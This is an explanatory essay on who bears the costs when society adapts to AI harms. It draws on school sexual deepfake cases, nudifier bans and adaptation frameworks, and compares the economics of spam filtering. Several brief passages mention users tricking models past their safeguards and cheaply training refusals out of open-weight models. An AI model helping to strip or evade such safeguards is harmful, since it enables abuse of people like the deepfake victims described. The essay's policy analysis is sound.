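# Who bears the cost when society is expected to adapt to AI harms

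## What does it mean to ask society to adapt to a harm?

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means reducing the damage an AI capability does, taking as given that the capability exists and how widely it has spread. Prevention at source instead changes which capabilities companies build, what safeguards those capabilities have, or who can get them. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building sea walls. Researchers, companies and officials recommend adaptation mainly for harms that are hard to stop at the source, such as fraud and fake sexual images. The measures they propose include detection software, new criminal offences and teaching the public to distrust pictures. Each takes somebody's time or money, but proposals often don't say whose, or who lives with the harm the measures don't prevent.

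In August 2025 pupils at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, were passing around nude pictures of their classmates that someone had made with AI. Such a picture is a sexual deepfake: a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Two Associated Press reporters, Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy showing an AI-generated nude image*, followed one of the targets. She and two friends went to the guidance counsellor at about seven in the morning. The pictures were on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after the recipient views them. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, and the principal doubted that the pictures existed. That afternoon, on the school bus, the girl saw a boy showing them to a friend, and she attacked him. A disciplinary panel expelled her. The sheriff's department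 charged two boys. (The district maintains that it followed its protocols and that the public has heard a one-sided story.)

Somebody could have stepped in at several points, starting with the tool. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on "nudification" apps that undress the person in a photograph. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban covers selling such a system in the EU, putting it into service or using it there, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That same morning, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites from Germany and Italy. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. None of ten sites tested refused a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person on content grounds, and six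 returned a nude for free. The first morning is too early to judge the ban, but it is unlikely to remove all nudifiers from the web.

Society can also act against the maker of the image. Louisiana prosecuted the two boys under a new state law, and the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Another part of the Act targets the picture itself. Since May 2026, platforms must remove such an image and its known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency (FTC, 2026). A school could also work on the audience by teaching pupils to assume that any nude picture of a classmate is fake. And it could help the girl by believing her, keeping the boy off her bus and finding her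 a therapist.

### The chain from capability to damage

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort measures like these by where they act in a chain of five steps. In *development*, someone builds a capability. In *diffusion*, it becomes available to users. In *use*, someone employs it in a way that could do harm. *Initial harm* is the first harmful event that results. If the user intends harm, this event is the success of the first step in their plan. *Impact* is the further damage that follows.

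Anything that acts on development or diffusion is prevention at source (Bernardi and colleagues call it "capability-modifying"). Adaptation acts on the remaining steps, and it has three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer by making it harder or less worthwhile for the user. Defence makes the use fail. Remedy limits the damage once the use has succeeded. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who writes personalised scam emails with AI to get into a company's files. The company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy). Expected damage is roughly the number of harmful uses, which avoidance lowers, times the share that succeed, which defence lowers, times the damage from each success, which remedy lowers.

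Two items on this list are not what people usually mean by "adapting". One is criminal punishment, which Bernardi and colleagues classify as avoidance. The penalty comes after the act, but they place it before the harmful use because its main purpose is to deter. The other is compensation, which they classify as a remedy. They point out that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more than they used to earn, which would leave them no worse off, at least financially. By this definition, a society adapts to sexual deepfakes if it prosecutes every maker and pays every target, but also if it tells girls to develop a thicker skin. The claim that society will adapt therefore leaves open which response is meant, and critics who take it to mean only "get used to it" overlook most of the options.

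The EU ban combines prevention at source, by keeping nudifiers off the market, with avoidance, by forbidding people to use them.

Bernardi and colleagues let whoever applies the chain decide what counts as the initial harm. They describe it as roughly an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate a right, and they grant that one case may fit the chain in several equally valid ways. The choice matters a great deal for a sexual deepfake, though hardly at all for a stolen password. If the harm begins when a girl's classmates believe the picture of her is real, teaching them to disbelieve it is a defence, and a complete one if it works. If it begins when they look at a naked body with her face on it, whatever they believe, disbelief can only soften what follows. And if making the picture without her consent already violates a right, even deleting every copy before anyone has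 looked is only a remedy.

An Australian case shows why this question shouldn't be settled by definition alone. Ciccarelli (2026), in *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus*, interviewed Tarran Frost, who was 16 when classmates sent a fake nude of her from phone to phone. Someone had made it without AI, by taking a bikini picture from her Instagram account, erasing the clothes with a blemish tool and writing her misspelt name across the result. Frost thought it was too crude for anyone to believe, but at least one boy believed it and commiserated with her about the leak. She also said that "the principle of the situation" had hurt her more than the picture had. One person's recollection cannot show how common either reaction is, but it illustrates two limits of relying on disbelief. Some people believe even a crude fake, and the target may be hurt by something other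 than their belief.

### Institutions and individuals

Each kind of adaptation can come from an institution or from the person at risk, as road safety shows. Fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past, and Bernardi and colleagues attribute the fall partly to speed limits and safety campaigns, not only to pedestrians' greater caution. Speed limits take some time from drivers and require some policing by the state, while the burden of caution falls on pedestrians, who may not own a car. The same division applies in the school case.

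| Kind of measure | What an institution could do | What the target could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention at source | Ban nudifiers; drop them from app stores | Almost nothing |
| Avoidance | Prosecute people who make or share the images | Keep photographs of herself offline |
| Defence | Block known copies at upload; teach pupils to doubt such images | Warn friends that a fake is going round |
| Remedy | Remove copies; pay for therapy; award damages | Search for copies, file requests, change schools |

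In practice the columns overlap, because many institutional remedies start only when the target acts. The 48-hour deadline in the Take It Down Act starts with a valid request. If the picture is still up after that, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises reporting the platform to the agency through a website, which gives the target another task. European law has worked in a similar way. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) objects that the EU's rules act only after the harm and depend on victims to find and report the images. It calls for regulators to act on their own initiative. When the nudifier ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

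### Changed norms and dulled feelings

Some adaptation needs no new software or law. A norm shift is a change in what people believe, expect or condemn that makes an act less damaging to its target. Different shifts put pressure on different people. The technology writer Masnick (2026) wants the public to shun those who use nudifier apps, and adds that "norms take time to form". That shift would put pressure on the people who make the images. Onlookers could instead learn to shrug at any nude picture, assuming it is fake or nobody's business. This would require more of the audience, and the target would have to wait while the audience learns.

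Desensitization differs from a norm shift, though people easily confuse the two. It is a weaker emotional response after repeated exposure, and it can occur in the victim or in onlookers. A pupil who has seen fifty fake nudes may feel nothing at the next one and forward it, while another may still be shocked and refuse to pass it on, which helps the girl in the picture more.

Resilience is the capacity of a society as a whole to absorb harm, recover from it and adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, assessing possible responses, putting some into practice and measuring whether they worked. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting, and uses "adapting" only for changing systems so that the next shock does less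 harm. It classes media literacy as resistance and legal liability for makers of unauthorised synthetic content as adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more broadly, to cover both.

How a harm is spread matters because a society can be resilient on average while a few of its members are badly hurt. A harm is concentrated when a few people each lose a lot, and diffuse when many people each lose a little. Spending a minute a day deleting junk mail is a diffuse harm. Sexual deepfakes do concentrated harm, mostly to women. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That count is broad, since it includes members whose official portrait appeared beside a link to a nudifier and others who appeared only in leftover search results. The search found manipulated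 sexual images still online for eight members, all women.

### Four costs, and who bears them

Adaptation leaves four kinds of cost. For each, we can ask who bears it and who benefits from the technology that made adaptation necessary.

*Adaptation work* is the time, money and attention that people use to avoid, detect or repair a harm. In Thibodaux it included two visits to the counsellor in one day, the deputy's search, and two hearings with lawyers. When an institution does not do this work, some of it falls to other people. The district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports new data showing that many American educators know little about the risk of deepfakes. A school that has no plan avoids the work of making one, and a 13-year-old pupil has to persuade the adults that there is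 something to look for.

*Residual harm* is the harm that remains after adaptation. The girl entered therapy for depression and anxiety. Her father told Hollingsworth and Brook that she began skipping meals after she moved to an alternative school, so the pictures may not be the only cause of the harm.

*Withdrawal* means giving up a job, a platform, a public role or an activity to avoid harm. The girl missed the basketball season because she was expelled and put on probation, so that loss was a penalty, not a withdrawal. A classmate who deletes every photograph of herself, or decides not to run for student council, has withdrawn. Withdrawal is easy to overlook because it looks like success, since nobody makes a deepfake of her, the school receives no complaint, and the figures improve.

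Finally, there are *errors made by the defences themselves*, which miss guilty people and harm innocent ones. At the disciplinary hearing, the girl's attorney asked why the deputy had not looked at the accused boy's phone, and why that boy could still ride the girl's bus. The principal answered that "kids lie a lot". That assumption may usually serve a school well, but here it failed girls who were telling the truth. General disbelief also creates a liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. If everyone learns to doubt compromising pictures, a boy caught on video passing the images around can claim the video is fake. Prevention at source makes errors too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, and Masnick, who is critical of the apps, thinks the law is so overbroad that it is plainly unconstitutional.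 An overbroad ban would burden people with lawful uses for image tools.

Most of the technology's benefits go to other people. The ten sites that Mantzarlis examined drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU. They relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and at least two sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Such a model has many harmless users, who benefit from its openness and never meet victims such as the girl on the bus.

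Bengio and colleagues judge that AI developers bear only part of the potential losses from the risks their systems create, and have little incentive to spend on resilience. Resilience benefits so many parties that each is tempted to let others pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for safeguarding societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. Bengio and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much governments should pay, and add that there is little evidence yet on which measures work.

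## What do the main proposals for adapting to AI ask, and of whom?

The case for adaptation starts from the observation that building the world's most capable AI model gets more expensive each year, while matching last year's best gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. If the price kept falling at that rate, it would be about $46,000 by 2024 and $4,600 by 2026, an amount many individuals could pay.

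The trend undermines some policies more than others. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that a government can follow progress in the best models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But if it wants to keep criminals from getting a particular AI capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually the authorities would have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

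Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but some release models without safeguards, and users can trick other models into ignoring theirs. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply train the refusals away. Weights also leak. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model was online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites newer work finding that removing safety training from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is easier than making them better at biology.

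Restrictions that do work can also stop people from doing useful things. Removing virology from a model's capabilities, for example, would keep it from helping medical students as well as bioterrorists. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues showing that if a model cannot distinguish benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that restrictions also leave fewer companies building powerful models. Many products then depend on the same model, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all.

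The case for adaptation only partly fits sexual deepfakes. The capability is already cheap and widespread, so nobody can expect to eliminate it. But the argument that restrictions sacrifice benefits is much weaker here. General image models have many good uses, but an app sold for undressing people in photographs has hardly any, so a narrowly drafted ban would be worth having even if it stopped only some users. Advocates of adaptation can accept such a ban. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on capabilities, and Toner favours limited delays to the spread of dangerous ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, likewise states that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI.

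### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While only a few companies have a capability, others can see what criminals will soon be able to do, and the people who run vulnerable systems can prepare. Toner sketches some preparations for cyberattacks and biological attacks, disclaiming expertise in either field. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests educating infrastructure operators, building defensive software with the best models and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, the suggestions include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and researchers can do so by predicting the capability earlier. The buffer may still be too short. Toner writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly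 that several new threats arrive within a few years.

The AI company Anthropic put a version of this into practice in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Instead, it gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

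In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support the scheme, having proposed a similar one a year earlier, but they worry about who can use the head start. The partners include Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs in many other organisations, so repairing it protects far more people than the partners themselves. But someone has to write, test and install each repair, and AI speeds up the discovery of flaws more than it speeds up this work. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems and cannot compete with banks for security staff. They used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, and open-weight models trail the best ones by about eight months, so a hospital has little time to find and train people.

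Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to identify the organisations that most need help, fund tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. They point to a US programme spending more than $40 million on automated repair of hospital software. They also suggest that banks and pension funds contribute, since they would lose money if shared software or infrastructure failed. AI companies have begun to pay for some of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI will provide AI tools, training and technical help, starting with operators of essential services in the United States. The operators' own staff will still have to supervise the tools.

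Giving some defenders early access to an AI model also makes everyone else wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) contains a simple model of the effect. If a withheld AI model has usefulness *q*, and the probability of finding a substitute by a certain date is *a* for a well-resourced actor and *b* for a poorly resourced one, withholding gives the well-resourced actor an expected advantage of *q*(*a* − *b*). If *a* is 80% and *b* is 30%, that advantage is half the model's usefulness. Releasing the model would add only 20% of its usefulness to what the well-resourced actor could expect to have anyway, but 70% for the poorly resourced one. Withholding therefore mainly delays people who have few alternatives, including small hospitals as well as the amateur criminals the policy is meant to delay. On the paper's baseline assumptions, giving defenders the model first is the best policy if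 everyone can use it immediately. A hospital that needs a year to start using it benefits much less.

A buffer also doesn't help with capabilities that have already spread. Pupils can already make a sexual deepfake with a free website, so their classmates can no longer prepare in advance.

### Counting costs without asking whose they are

As a more general test of adaptive measures, Bernardi and colleagues say researchers should consider a measure's cost-effectiveness and its effect on beneficial activity. Both criteria are reasonable, but neither addresses who bears the cost. Suppose a platform could build a filter for £100,000 or leave 2,000 people to spend ten hours each searching for copies of their own images. Those 20,000 hours are worth more than the filter costs at any wage above £5 an hour, but an evaluator who looks only at budgets would record them as free. Counting unpaid hours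 would correct the total, though it wouldn't show whether a few people were doing most of the searching.

They do consider distribution elsewhere in their paper. They want anyone who maps a threat to consider the interests and views of all relevant stakeholders, which should include the people the threat would harm. They also list compensation among the remedies for cyberattacks because it spreads the cost. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post on the same framework in the newsletter AI Resilience, Bernardi extends the idea to fraud victims, who could recover some or all of their money through insurance or compensation, but doesn't say who would fund the payments. The post also describes a harm that is already happening, in which high-school pupils make deepfakes that humiliate women and girls.

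Most of the work in the paper's nine recommendations falls to institutions. AI companies should test their models and release them in stages, and governments should fund research and may need to criminalise certain harmful uses. Non-profit organisations can run trial schemes for reporting incidents, while teachers and journalists explain to the public what AI can do. The recommendations mostly treat individuals as people to inform. The newsletter post is more explicit about what individuals would do with the information, saying that consumers may "have to make use of new tools or change their behaviour". These changes are adaptation work, and some, such as no longer posting photographs, are a form of withdrawal.

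### Control at the lowest possible level

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the parties that can control an AI system from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, deploying organisations and end users. Restriction places control as high in this ranking as possible, while resilience usually places it at the "lowest possible level". One reason is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every setting in which people will use it, whereas a hospital that deploys the model knows its own wards.

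The ranking does not include victims, so it does not make them responsible for protecting themselves. Its lowest level is the end user, who in the case of a nudifier is the boy who uploads the photograph. The girl in the photograph has neither built nor used anything, and nor has a pensioner who gets a call from a fraudster using a cloned voice. Decentralised control makes sense when the user wants the system to work safely and knows the circumstances best. When the user is the source of the danger, the lowest level at which control could work is the app or the platform, and for some harms it may be the government.

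Narayanan and Kapoor are more specific than most about payment. They want governments to compensate people who lose out from automation and to strengthen the social safety net. They also suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed. This would make the industry pay for some of the residual harm, but the money would go to workers and creative professions, not to people abused by other users. Legal liability could cover abuse, but they have reservations about relying on it because causes can be hard to establish and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful technology.

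Their essay recommends resilience mainly for catastrophic risks. They later wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they should have been clearer about its role in "more diffuse risks". That phrase seems to cover serious harm to individuals as well as small losses spread over many people, since their examples of unexpected social effects include AI companions and "AI psychosis". They want institutions to react quickly to such effects without trying to prevent all harm. A quick reaction spares later victims, but the people whose injuries first revealed the problem don't benefit unless somebody also helps them recover.

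### Grants, incentives and untested measures

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, set out four priorities for its spending on resilience in Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's impact on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. In cybersecurity, it expects to spend significant sums on organisations that cannot afford the defences large companies buy, the gap Ee and Kraprayoon describe.

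Sexual deepfakes at school would fit most obviously under the programme for young people. It will focus first on independent research into how AI affects human connection, learning and development, to guide families, schools and policymakers. Better evidence would be useful, especially to schools that have no plan, but families would still have to act on the guidance. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also announces OpenAI grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. Grants can start work that markets neglect, but the donor chooses which harms to address, and a victim whose case falls outside the programme has no claim to the money.

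Governments have other ways to raise funds, which affect different people. Bengio and colleagues discuss tax credits and promises to buy defensive products, which both draw on public money. They also discuss liability and insurance, which can change how losses are divided. They describe the current efforts that this money would support as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. The right measure may also vary with a community's language, location and income, so one that works in a rich city school could fail elsewhere.

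For synthetic media, Bengio and colleagues give examples that include media literacy, legal liability and detecting fakes on platforms. For recovery, they list ways to notify customers, business partners, the media and the public that something is fake. This could repair a company's reputation after a forged announcement. It would do less for someone like Tarran Frost, the Australian teenager, because what her classmates believed was only part of what hurt her. The list leaves out therapy and help with finding copies, but it is illustrative, so the omission doesn't mean that Bengio and colleagues oppose either.

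### When resilience becomes a reason to accept more risk

Some researchers distrust the word "resilience." In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that talk of resilience makes a technology seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people it affects, who must then adjust. They note that technology companies have used the word to promote their philanthropy and to oppose regulation.

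One proposal is to measure what companies contribute to resilience. It adapts a framework for assessing how well a country could withstand AI risks, and applies it to companies that deploy AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for their users. Wide deployment counts as a source of vulnerability, because more people depend on the product. Monitoring tools and customer support help users cope with a failure, while limits on risky uses and open reporting of past failures help prevent the next one. The method has been tried on Microsoft's public documents, and it could help distinguish companies that build resilience from those that only talk about it. However, much of the help it credits goes to a company's own users, and a person can be the target of a deepfake without using any AI product.

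A resilient society may also end up with more risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the acceptability of a release depend partly on how much harm the receiving society can safely absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended country but not in a poorly defended one. This is a sensible safety rule, but it creates an awkward incentive. If a country pays for better defences and developers respond by releasing more dangerous models, the result is wider access to AI instead of less harm, and developers and their users gain from work that others paid for. The rule also applies to society as a whole, so a release could be acceptable even if a few hundred pupils could not absorb the harm.

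Großmann argues that resilience must be "built fairly", with attention to where AI's harms fall as well as its benefits. He makes this point in one sentence of a paper mainly about the limits of making AI systems follow human values, and gives no test of what is fair. The paper is more definite about responsibility, and says that people who deploy AI agents, enable their actions or supply them with resources should remain identifiable and accountable. An expert's essay in a 2026 study by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre, says more about fairness, arguing that in countries where many workers lack secure jobs, coping strategies and training in digital skills are not enough without social protection and help for people changing jobs.

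Most of these proposals assign the work to institutions, so it would be unfair to treat them as advice to victims. The suggestion that people should shrug off sexual deepfakes comes from other writers. Most of the proposals also concern catastrophes, such as engineered diseases or attacks on power grids. In a catastrophe many people suffer at once, and a government has an obvious reason to pay. Neither is true when a fraudster empties one bank account or a pupil makes a fake nude image of one classmate, and the proposals give such cases less attention. People who study the abuse make more specific demands. Shultz and colleagues, for example, want European regulators to act on sexual deepfakes on their own initiative. The table shows who would act and pay under the broader proposals, and which remaining harms those proposals mention.

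| Proposal | Who must act | Who pays | Residual harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Governments, AI companies, researchers, non-profits, educators, journalists | Governments, philanthropists and private bodies | Losses from successful cyberattacks; income lost to automation |
| Toner | Infrastructure operators, governments, companies, individuals | Not specified | Attacks that come before defences are ready |
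| Ee and Kraprayoon | Governments, AI developers, security firms, infrastructure operators | Mainly governments, perhaps with banks and investors | Attacks on hospitals, utilities and ports that lag behind |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The least centralised party able to exercise control; governments for the safety net | Governments, partly through taxes on AI companies | Losses from automation; damage to journalism and the arts |
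| Zaremba | Researchers, industry and public institutions, with grants for some | The OpenAI Foundation, for its own programmes | Disrupted careers, which a separate programme covers |
| Bengio and colleagues | Governments, companies, platforms, educators | Left to policymakers | Potential losses that AI developers do not bear |
| Großmann | AI developers and affected institutions | Not specified | Harm from interactions among AI systems, people and institutions |

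## Who paid for the adaptation to spam?

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud the people who answer. In the early 2000s there was so much that people worried email would become unusable. Stopping it at the source was unlikely to work, because anyone can email any address for almost nothing, and a spammer can work from a country whose police aren't interested. Mail providers adapted instead, and became good enough at hiding spam that most people now rarely think about it. This is about as favourable a case for adaptation as there is, but it still cost a great deal, and the spammers paid almost none of it.

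### How filters made email usable

A blocklist is a shared list of the internet addresses of machines known to send spam. When a machine tries to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up its address and can refuse the message without scanning its contents. This takes little computing, but it can also block legitimate mail, because several customers of a hosting company may share one address.

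Content filters examine the message itself. Early statistical filters counted how often each word appeared in mail that users had already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the name of a certain drug appears in 5% of spam but only 0.05% of legitimate mail. A message containing the name is then 100 times as likely to be spam as not. If it also contains the recipient's surname, and surnames are ten times as common in legitimate mail, the odds fall to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The filter combines many words in this way and moves the message to the spam folder if the result passes a threshold. Every click on "report spam" gives the filter another example to learn from.

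Email originally let a sender put any address in the "from" line, so a spammer could pose as a bank. Sender authentication partly fixes this. The bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF) and a key for checking the digital signature on each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the bank tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Authentication lets providers reliably tie a reputation to a domain, but it doesn't prove that a message is welcome, since spammers can authenticate domains of their own. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate the mail they send to personal accounts.

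The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 gave recipients limited protection. It forbids false sender details and misleading subject lines in commercial email, and requires senders to give a postal address and a way to opt out. It doesn't require prior consent, so each company can email a person until that person tells it to stop. Congress therefore left a small part of the adaptation, unsubscribing, to recipients. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients can't. The Act also overrode a stricter California law that would have required consent and let recipients claim $1,000 for each message. Honest marketers mostly complied with the Act, which made their mail easier to stop, but criminals ignored it.

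### A hundred dollars lost for each dollar earned

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, less than the $50 billion that other writers had often quoted. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains that the estimate combines technology costs with user costs, which are the number of messages that get past the filters multiplied by the cost of dealing with each. If a message takes five seconds to recognise and delete, and the reader's time is worth $25 an hour, it costs about 3.5 cents. In an interview for *The surprising economics of spam* (Wood, 2012), Rao also counted the legitimate messages that filters hide by mistake as a cost.

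Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, relying on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations and watched them at work. The $20 billion cost of spam is 100 times that amount.

Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on other people an externality. A spammer who expects to earn $1,000 from a week's mailing will go ahead if his own expenses are below $1,000, although at this ratio everyone else loses about $100,000. If he had to pay even 2% of that damage, he would lose money and stop. The difficulty is collecting the 2% from somebody who hides his identity. Society could in theory do better by paying all the spammers their $200 million to stay at home, except that the offer would attract more spammers. (The ratio is also an average. One spammer's retirement wouldn't save 100 times his earnings,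 because providers would still need their filters.)

The ratio of 100 to 1 compares costs in the United States with spammers' worldwide revenue, so a worldwide ratio would be higher. Using the spammers' profit instead of their gross revenue would also raise it, since their profit must have been smaller. However, Digitopoly puts their revenue at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67 to 1. Even if Rao and Reiley's cost estimate was twice the true cost and their revenue estimate was half the true revenue, the ratio would be 25 to 1. Rao gave Wood a similar figure for what car theft costs society per dollar the thief gains. Spam is a very wasteful way to earn money. The harm is also diffuse, since $20 billion was about $65 a year for each American.

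### Was the money well spent?

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, made similar estimates for online crime in general. They separated victims' direct losses from the cost of defence and from indirect losses, such as the business banks lose because customers distrust the internet. One of their examples is a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. It sent a third of all spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. A third of that spending is about $120 for each dollar the botnet earned, which is close to Rao and Reiley's ratio even though it excludes users' time. MIT Technology Review reported that another botnet, Grum, earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost a fifth of the world's spam.

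From figures like these, Anderson and colleagues concluded that society should spend less on protecting itself in advance and much more on catching criminals. They roughly estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and $400 million on policing cybercrime. A few gangs were behind many incidents, so a few arrests could have saved many people a lot of work. But the police who received the complaints were often in a different country from the gang, and Russia in particular did not cooperate enough. Internet providers continued to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on dealing with spam.

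Most of the same team repeated the exercise seven years later. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) estimated that new kinds of computer crime caused losses of tens of cents per citizen per year, while defence cost tens of dollars. Clayton (2020), one of the team, said in a talk that the loss was 10 cents per person and the spending on defence about $100.

That comparison probably overstates the waste. The tens of dollars also buy protection against payment fraud and similar crimes, which cost each citizen tens of dollars, so the spending is much closer to the losses than it appears. Losses may also be low because the defences work. Rao and Reiley say spam would cost far more if firms hadn't invested in filtering. The studies are a good argument for pursuing the people who run botnets, but not for ending filtering, since a mail provider that switched off its filter would soon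 lose its customers.

### Where the four costs fell

Mail providers did most of the adapting, and their customers paid for it through subscriptions, advertising or their employers' software budgets. A large provider can spread the cost of a filter over millions of accounts, so each customer's share is small. Some providers benefited. Anderson and colleagues predicted that Google and Microsoft might be the long-term winners, as spam drove people to webmail services with good filters.

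Most of the harm from spam was spread thinly across society, but the owners of infected computers bore more of it, since spammers were using their machines and electricity. About 6% of British broadband subscribers had a computer in a botnet at some point in 2010. Cleaning up infected machines cost an average of low tens of dollars per citizen a year, but the owner of an infected machine might have to spend hundreds.

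Filters also make mistakes, and these hurt some senders much more than others. If a filter wrongly hides one legitimate message in a thousand, someone who receives 5,000 a year loses five, and may find them in the spam folder. A big retailer has a long record of sending mail and staff who know the providers' rules, but a two-person firm that runs its own mail server has little reputation, and a spammer may be using a neighbouring internet address. If the server lands on a blocklist, everything the firm sends to a major provider can disappear. The owner must work out what happened, apply for removal and wait, and has no contract with the provider that is refusing the mail. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a message that never arrives leaves little trace and the firm may conclude that a customer wasn't interested.

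The easiest solution for such a firm is to give up its server and pay a large provider to handle its mail. This is a mild form of withdrawal. Another is writing an email address on a web page as "name at example dot com" to hide it from programs that harvest addresses. On a larger scale, Anderson and colleagues mention that banks miss the chance to contact customers by email.

The remaining harm fell on the few people who still answered fraudulent mail. In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of releasing a large one that doesn't exist. Then another obstacle appears, with another fee, and in extreme cases this continues until the victim is bankrupt. Anderson and colleagues guessed that Britain lost $50 million a year this way, and admitted that they had no real evidence for the number. They also left victims' distress out of their estimates, partly because it is hard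 to measure. The omission could be large. For an average robbery, they cite British government figures of £109 stolen and distress valued at £3,048.

### Why spam was easy to adapt to

Most spam does very little harm per message. A user who sees an advertisement for fake pills loses a few seconds, so a filter can let some spam through and still succeed. Filtering out a legitimate message is usually bearable too, because the spam folder keeps it for a while.

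An email provider also has the advantage of seeing millions of people's mail. When the first few hundred recipients report a message, which takes each of them a second or two, the provider can hide it from everyone else. It has good reason to filter spam, because customers can leave if their inboxes fill with it. Companies rarely have such a direct incentive to remove sexual deepfakes, because the person pictured may not be a customer of the site that hosts the image.

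Finally, spam isn't personal. The spammer doesn't know or care who the recipients are, and nobody thinks less of them for receiving it. Once they delete the message, it does them no further harm. Spam is also easier to recognise because everyone gets the same text.

AI changes the last of these conditions most. A language model can write each recipient a different, grammatical message that includes details from their public profile. Filters that look for familiar wording or bad spelling will catch fewer of these messages. But spammers still have to send them from somewhere, so blocklists, sender authentication and limits on new accounts keep much of their value. Providers can also use language models in their filters. Large companies will likely keep fighting ordinary advertising spam, with users paying indirectly. Personalised fraud is more worrying because one convincing message can cost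 its reader a lot of money.

### When nobody can throw the message away

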